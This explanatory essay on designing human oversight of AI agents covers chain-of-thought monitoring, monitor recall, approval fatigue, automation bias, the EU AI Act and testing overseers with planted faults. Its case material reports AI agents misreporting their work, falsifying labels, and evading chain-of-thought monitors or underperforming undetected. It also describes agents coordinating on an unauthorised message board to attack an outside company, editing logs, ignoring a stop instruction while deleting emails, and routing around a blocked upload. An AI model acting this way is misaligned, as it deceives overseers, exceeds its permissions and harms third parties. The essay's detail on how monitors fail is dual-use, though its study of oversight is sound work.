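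A good display for this task would put the two results side by side, "Agent's report: 200 of 200. Fresh run: 197 of 200," and link to the three failures. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, propose a similar use of automated checks for medication instructions written by a language model. If the text contradicts the dosage in the patient's data, the system sends it to a human reviewer before release. They treat the checks as warnings of risk and leave the decision to the reviewer. They built this system but have not tested it with users.

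### How often agents misreport their work

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. It counted false claims in the models' final reports, including claims to have completed an action or verified a result. At the highest reasoning-effort setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the models needed a web search but had no working search tool, and Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI's products include an instruction to discourage deception, but both tests omitted it, so the results are better evidence of a difference between the models than of how often users encounter the problem.

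Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave both models a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that wrong labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations about falsified labels, Astra repeated the false claim to a human or withheld a correction. Asking an agent whether it is sure therefore cannot replace checking its work.

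Even at Astra's low rate, 100,000 such tasks would produce about 170 with false labels, and an overseer who read only the reports could not tell which. Apollo also doubted that the rate would hold outside the test. In 50.6 percent of samples at the highest effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

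### What a chain of thought is evidence of

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer or action. Reasoning can be sensible and still unfaithful if it leaves out the deciding factor. Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question. If the answer changes to match the hint but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause.

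A consideration that appears in an agent's reasoning may not have influenced its actions, either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges. In a group of runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds, Astra always considered in its reasoning which targets the task allowed, but often went on to attack others. It also often considered that the whole environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions.

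OpenAI had the same difficulty when it used a model to search Astra's reasoning for thoughts about graders that seemed to shape Astra's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's judgements do not establish that these thoughts caused the behaviour, because they depend on interpreting the text.

For oversight, a less demanding property may be enough. OpenAI measures monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour. Testers set up cases in which they know that the model misbehaved, and calculate the monitor's recall:

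recall = misbehaving runs that the monitor flags / all misbehaving runs.

One paper compares three monitors. The first is given the task and the chain of thought but none of the actions, the second is given the actions and their results but not the reasoning, and the full-context monitor is given both. For many highly destructive actions, the action log alone is enough evidence. The reasoning matters more when the same action could be innocent. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a test gives wrong answers that look like those of a model that cannot do better.

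### GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, that Astra was less monitorable than Sol and that its chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card also reported significantly lower monitorability for the full-context monitor at most output lengths, so giving the monitor the log as well as the reasoning had not made up for the loss.

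OpenAI cautioned that most of the evidence that Astra could escape detection came from tests that instructed it to try. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. The company also found no sign that Astra could hide working reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. If it cannot, undetected misbehaviour should mostly be limited to tasks it can do without writing its reasoning down.

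That limit is changing, however. Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and the UK institute's tests suggested that the length of task it could manage this way had grown about tenfold. Astra also had more control over what its reasoning text contained. OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 percent for Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra, according to Forkast. This makes the text less trustworthy as evidence for an overseer, although Forkast describes the rise as an improvement.

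The cause is unsettled. Astra passes text repeatedly through the same part of its network, which lets it do more computation between written words. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning. OpenAI was quite confident that the architecture did not explain the greater control, which increased during training along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all.

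Lower monitorability also complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models and had a monitor grade the results for misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags in the serious categories and Sol 73. But the monitor judged behaviour by the chain of thought. If it had caught 90 percent of Sol's serious cases and only 42 percent of Astra's, the true totals would have been equal:

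73 / 0.90 ≈ 34 / 0.42 ≈ 81.

Those catch rates are invented, but tests that counted the models' actions instead of reading their thoughts suggest a real improvement. In one, OpenAI placed a forbidden target near a very hard task. At the highest effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra made none. Even so, an overseer should check that the monitor works as well on the new model before taking fewer flags to mean less misbehaviour.

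### What OpenAI's staff saw in 2026

The July incident began with tests of how well the agents could find security flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble before the break-in of 11 to 13 July.

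| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The information did not lead to an effective response |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to the security tests and a message board | On-call staff advised that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | A failed software service with an unauthorised user and altered settings | They rebuilt the service and fixed the flaw they had found; tests resumed on 7 July |
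| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in, a day old | They asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | They investigated, and soon began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's findings | They told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved |

The alert that led to the discovery came eight days after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the 5 July failure did not know that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. The engineers' warnings before Three Mile Island had similarly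 stalled inside organisations.

The agents' chains of thought were the most informative signal and were available throughout, but nobody was reading them. Several agents wrote there that they were attacking an outside company, and one called this "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI already had monitors for chains of thought and ran them on most of its staff's use of coding agents and on many training runs, but not on these tests. The evidence was out of the overseers' view, as the drain-tank gauges were for the operators at Three Mile Island.

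OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, an advantage they would not have in a new incident. Wijk and colleagues did not check the estimate, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

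OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. In June the on-call staff had let the tests continue because they saw no need to stop them, but responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

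Such a rule can work only if severe alerts are rare. At five minutes each, one person could review Astra's 34 serious flags from the replay of staff tasks in under three hours. Its less serious flags, mostly for faults such as overstated success, covered about 7,400 tasks (13.62 percent) and would take more than 600 hours.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Goedicke and colleagues directly link Three Mile Island's displays to opaque AI, and ask designers for "state legibility", meaning that a control should show the state of the system behind it. Much of this also applies to agents. An overseer should see evidence of the result, not just a claim that something is done, and the evidence should come from a source that the agent cannot alter. In July, agents edited some copies of their logs, but Wijk and colleagues saw no case of agents successfully changing past entries in the records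 that the investigators used.

The analogy weakens because reading a valve's position sensor does not affect how the valve moves, whereas training a model can change both its conduct and the signals about its conduct. If a training system penalises every chain of thought that mentions cheating, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn only not to mention it. Both outcomes earn the same score, and in both the overseer would see fewer mentions of cheating.

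Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning text, yet the model's control over that text still increased during training. An agent can also react to its overseer within a single task. When testers told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, it sometimes wrote disproportionately less of it and occasionally evaded detection by a monitor that saw only the reasoning.

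Engineers who doubt a valve's indicator can eventually open the pipe to check it, but nobody can directly inspect a model's aim to check its chain of thought. Testers get round this by instructing a model to misbehave, so that they know what the monitor should find. But this calibrates the monitor on requested misbehaviour, which may look different from misbehaviour that arises without instruction. A detector that reads activations has the same problem, because somebody must first label its training examples.

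Failure rates are also less stable. Engineers could estimate how often relief valves stick by counting openings at many plants. An agent's conduct depends much more on its situation. In the security tests, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, that 22 percent supplied 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore

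(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one of the others. An overseer who had measured the agents' behaviour on solvable tasks would have had little warning.

### Keeping chain-of-thought monitoring without relying on it

The July incident is good evidence for keeping the chain of thought. The agents worked hard to make their actions look legitimate to an automated grader, but Wijk and colleagues found that they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The chains of thought let investigators establish why agents had joined the attack, which they could not have learned from the log alone. They also let OpenAI look back through training and find that cheating had increased.

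OpenAI's own researchers had warned that this source of evidence might not last. Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and several colleagues helped write a mid-2025 paper that called the chain of thought valuable but "fragile". After Astra's release, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping the chain of thought readable. Without one, a company that gave up readable reasoning for better performance would pressure its competitors to do the same.

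Critics object that companies already rely on it too much. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a very high chance that within a year it will no longer be able to do what it is now used for. The forecast is based on one change of model, and OpenAI hopes to reverse the trend. But the company also wrote that if later models declined as much, it would soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current monitors.

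Both positions are consistent with the arithmetic, because a fall in recall weakens the evidence from a clean reading much more than the evidence from an alarm. Suppose that 1 percent of runs involve misbehaviour and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. The same kind of calculation as for the relief valve's position sensor then gives these results for two levels of recall.

| Monitor's recall | Chance of misbehaviour after a flag | Chance after no flag |
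|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 29% | 0.6% |

When recall falls from 90 to 40 percent, a flag still justifies an investigation, but an unflagged run is six times as likely to contain misbehaviour. An interface should therefore never show "no flag" as a green light. It could instead show "nothing found" next to the monitor's latest measured recall for that model and the result of a check that does not depend on the agent's words. Whoever maintains the display would have to remeasure recall for every new model, since the figure for Sol would have given Astra's overseers too much confidence.

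## Making it possible for an overseer of AI to intervene

A monitor that flags a harmful action can prevent harm only if somebody can act on the flag. Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's servers and a monitor flags a command that would delete a folder. The overseer has to notice that the command needs a decision, and decide before the files are deleted or while somebody can still restore them. They need a control that really stops the agent, and enough time to consider this case even when others are waiting. Afterwards, they have to check whether the folder is intact.

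In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) take four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and others: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. The crew at Three Mile Island had the power, since they could close the block valve, but lacked the knowledge to recognise the risk.

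### Approving actions and monitoring them

A company can make an AI agent wait for a person's approval before each action, or let it work while a person watches and can stop, change or reverse what it does. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) follows Baum and Laux in treating these as different in kind. An approver is part of the process, because nothing happens without them, while someone who monitors stands outside the process and corrects it. On this view, only the monitor is an overseer in the full sense, and an approver who says yes as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

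This is too strict for rare and important decisions. A manager who approves one large payment a week may examine it closely, but an AI agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day, and most of its requests are harmless.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can edit certain files but cannot reach the internet. The agent would have had to interrupt the user for permission for each of the other 720. Instead, a second agent reviewed them, approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the first agent found a safer way to continue, so only three questions reached the user.

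The user could plausibly give three questions proper attention. But the reviewing agent sees only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its purpose could make a harmful request look ordinary or do harm inside the sandbox.

### How approval becomes routine

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if only 3 percent of requests were bad, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. A test of their attention has to include requests that a careful person would refuse.

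Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the company changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. It also gave these commands to its classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
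| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. Together they would have caught 89.6 percent, so the human reviewer would have added almost nothing. Testers refused only 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. Apparently, the commands that the classifier missed also tended to be harder for people to recognize as dangerous.

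Anthropic was defending its decision to replace these requests with the classifier by default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and real users may be more careful. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would explain that decline, but so might the fact that people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

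An agent's request for approval often gives the user little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

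Even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action itself. An agent might read a list of customers, copy part of it into a report, and ask an hour later to publish the report. The last request looks harmless unless the screen also shows where the report's contents came from.

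Asking people to approve fewer actions does not by itself make them more careful. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond its assigned tasks. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

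| Arrangement | Requests per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model refers the doubtful ones | 10.0 | 54% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The rules did little because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 they set, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. The comparison is imperfect, since Yan later added people to the rules group without random assignment. An action also counted as excessive if it lay outside the task, even if the user welcomed it. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Participants in all three groups reported having a lot of control, which suggests that asking overseers whether they feel in control is a poor way to find out whether they are.

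Some systems use past approvals to set future permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. A system that learned from such approvals would permanently allow actions that an overseer had approved without paying attention.

People seem to give larger decisions more thought. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of the plans its agent presented, though many rejections were probably about how to do the work, not safety. With experience, users also move from approving to monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run without approval in over 40 percent of sessions, up from about 20 percent for new users. Experienced users also interrupted it more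 often, 9 percent of the time compared with 5 percent for new users.

### Stopping an agent in time

An overseer has more time to intervene when an action can be undone. If an agent edits a file and the system keeps the old version, the overseer can review the edit the next morning, but if the agent sends a confidential document to a stranger, even a review a minute later is too late. The agent should therefore wait for approval before irreversible actions and carry on with reversible ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action can be undone, so that users do not treat every deletion as equally risky.

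A stop control has to work even if the agent ignores it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instructions were only text for the agent to interpret. A dependable control ends the agent's program or revokes its passwords and access, using software that the agent cannot change. It must also stop any other agents that the agent has started.

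Blocking a single action may not be enough, because agents are built to look for another way to complete a task. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. Under Anthropic's design, the agent goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

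Stopping an agent can also do damage. If it is halfway through moving a database, halting it may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. The designer needs to work out beforehand where the agent can safely pause, and let the overseer choose between pausing at one of those points and halting immediately.

Alerts can also queue, as alarms do in a control room. If 40 arrive within ten minutes and each takes two minutes to judge, the overseer finishes 70 minutes after the burst ends. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 840 more steps in that time, unless the system paused it when an alert appeared.

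### How many alerts one person can judge

Monitoring reduces the number of cases that a person must judge, but false alarms can still make up most of them. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions in a day and ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

10 × 0.90 + 9,990 × 0.01 = 9 + 99.9 ≈ 109 alerts.

An overseer who spends two minutes on each of the day's 108 alerts needs about 3.6 hours to review them. Only nine of the alerts, or 8 percent, are real, and the overseer never sees one other harmful action because it triggers no alert. With ten times as many agents, the reviews would take 36 hours a day, enough work for five people.

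Rates from a working system show how much false alarms matter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier, two-stage version of the auto mode classifier. A fast filter flagged anything doubtful, and a slower check then reconsidered those flags. The table applies the measured rates to the same 10,000 actions, as if a person reviewed every flag.

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms | Review time |
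|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Illustrative monitor | 9.0 | 100 | 3.6 hours |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 28.6 hours |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 8.3 | 40 | 1.6 hours |

The second stage saves 27 hours of review but misses about one more harmful action each day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed action does. The miss rate is also uncertain. In Anthropic's test on only 52 risky actions from real use, the system missed 17 percent, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 30 percent.

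In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it erase the history. The user can say in seconds whether they agreed, so these cases are good candidates for the few interruptions a system makes.

A company can also calculate an acceptable false-alarm rate from the time its overseer has. In one hour a person can judge 30 alerts. If nine are real, the monitor can raise at most 21 false alarms among 9,990 harmless actions, a rate of 0.2 percent. If it raises more, the overseer will either fall behind or spend less time on each case. Jerry and colleagues suggest that a supervisor track the number of cases sent for review and how often reviewers overrule the system, which would reveal a growing workload before it became an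 alarm flood.

### Automation bias

An overseer who has time to review a case may still accept the machine's answer without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers can measure it by recording people's own judgements, then showing them wrong outputs and counting how often they abandon a correct answer. An earlier meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice from clinical decision systems raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26 percent.

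Single experiments have found much larger effects. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it.

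Evidence shown with an answer can make the bias worse. According to *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly by themselves and 82.6 percent with help from a language model. When the physicians had been wrong and the model was right, a citation supporting its advice raised the rate at which they adopted it from 34 to 77 percent. But a citation also lowered their resistance to wrong advice from 92 to 35 percent, which would have made them worse overseers even though they did better overall.

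The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Designers can therefore make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it, with one click for each and no extra form to fill in after a rejection.

Other studies have found little or no bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found bias and four that did not. The evidence for bias was weakest where experts did work that resembled their real jobs, and several of the studies that found bias used online workers with no stake in the answer. This is also a reason for caution about the results from Anthropic's paid testers.

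*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 percent of observations, and they clearly adopted an AI error in 0.2 percent. These percentages count every observation, including the many in which the AI was right. For an overseer, the useful figure is the share of the AI's errors they catch. The same 0.2 percent would mean that the pathologists adopted 20 percent of the AI's errors if it was wrong in 1 percent of observations, but 4 percent of its errors if it was wrong in 5 percent.

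### Learning whether an intervention worked

After stopping or correcting an agent, the overseer needs to see whether the intervention worked. A "stop requested" message shows only that the command was given. The screen should then show whether the agent has taken any further action, and after that whether the files, payments or messages are in the state the overseer wanted.

Without such feedback, people may lose interest in the work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months in 2026. An AI learning assistant chatted with 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five of the anonymised conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The course had 2,493 interactions, far too many for the tutors to watch live.

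The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. After two months, the researchers updated the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

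The filter helped most with the monotony, because tutors could choose the conversations worth their attention. Sharing gave them a sense of community. All but one tutor reported feeling more competent than before. But they still doubted that their comments mattered, since the assistant had changed only once, and they still felt cut off from the students. All but one rated the work as equally or less sociable than before.

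Some tutors also contradicted one another, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard or show where reviewers disagree, but that somebody in charge has to set the standard. The tutors had the new interface for only about three weeks. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, so it is better evidence about why overseers lose motivation than about how well they perform.

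In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held in 2025, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline marks. An interface could support this by listing the system's known weaknesses and sorting the cases accordingly. Participants also asked for a clear role, an understanding of how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers.

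### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some of this for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including through suitable interface tools. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, for example in hiring, education or credit, so most coding agents fall outside the category.

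The person assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

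Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have separate duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

The Act does not specify how many cases an overseer may handle or what share of errors they must catch. Jerry and colleagues criticise it for giving designers little guidance on building effective oversight. A provider might supply a stop button and a warning about automation bias but still leave the overseer with 15 seconds per case.

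These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already had their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Green's objection

The American researcher Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight the policies require. The rules then make a faulty or controversial system look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Agencies and suppliers can also shift responsibility to that person, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

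Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

Defenders of oversight reply that poor results often come from poor conditions. An overseer with 15 seconds per case, no independent information and no working stop control would fail however capable they were, but a designer can improve all three. The legal scholar Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and suggests designing institutions on that assumption, as democracies do with officials. Removing the overseer may also leave people with nobody to appeal to when a system wrongly refuses them a benefit.

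These replies show that oversight can be improved, but not that any particular overseer is effective, so they don't answer Green's demand for evidence. Anthropic's experiment illustrates why such evidence is needed. A company that kept the human approver alongside the classifier could truthfully say that a person had approved every action, even though that person caught hardly any dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

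### Testing an overseer with planted faults

A company can get that evidence by planting faults to which it knows the correct response. It first has to decide what the overseer should do in each case, which the tutors' managers had not done. The overseers should know that tests happen, but not when. A planted command must be harmless if someone approves it. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the words on the screen.

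Suppose the overseer with 109 alerts a day receives two planted ones as well. They add four minutes of work and barely change how often an alert is real. After 30 working days there are 60 results. If the overseer has caught 45, the estimated catch rate is 75 percent, with a plausible range of about 63 to 84 percent. Since the monitor passes on only 90 percent of harmful actions, the two together would stop roughly

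0.90 × 0.75 ≈ 68 percent.

This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are all obvious, the result will overstate how well the overseer spots real faults. So some should resemble faults that people have missed before, and some should spread the harm over several innocent-looking actions. The company should also plant faults in the agent's actions before they reach the monitor, because the monitor and the overseer may miss the same cases, as Anthropic's testers and classifier tended to do.

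An overseer has to stop a faulty agent as well as recognise the fault, so some tests should require the overseer to stop an agent working on a copy of the real system. The testers can time the halt, check that the agent did nothing afterwards, and see whether the overseer also checked this. In a few runs the first stop command should fail, as it did for the researcher with the inbox, so the overseer has to notice that the agent is still running.

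The results can also show what to change. If overseers do well early in a shift and badly after 50 alerts, they need shorter shifts or fewer false alarms. If they recognise faults but stop the agent too late, the system should pause the agent before asking them to decide. If they cannot recognise a dangerous kind of action even with good information and enough time, their approval should not be the reason for allowing it.
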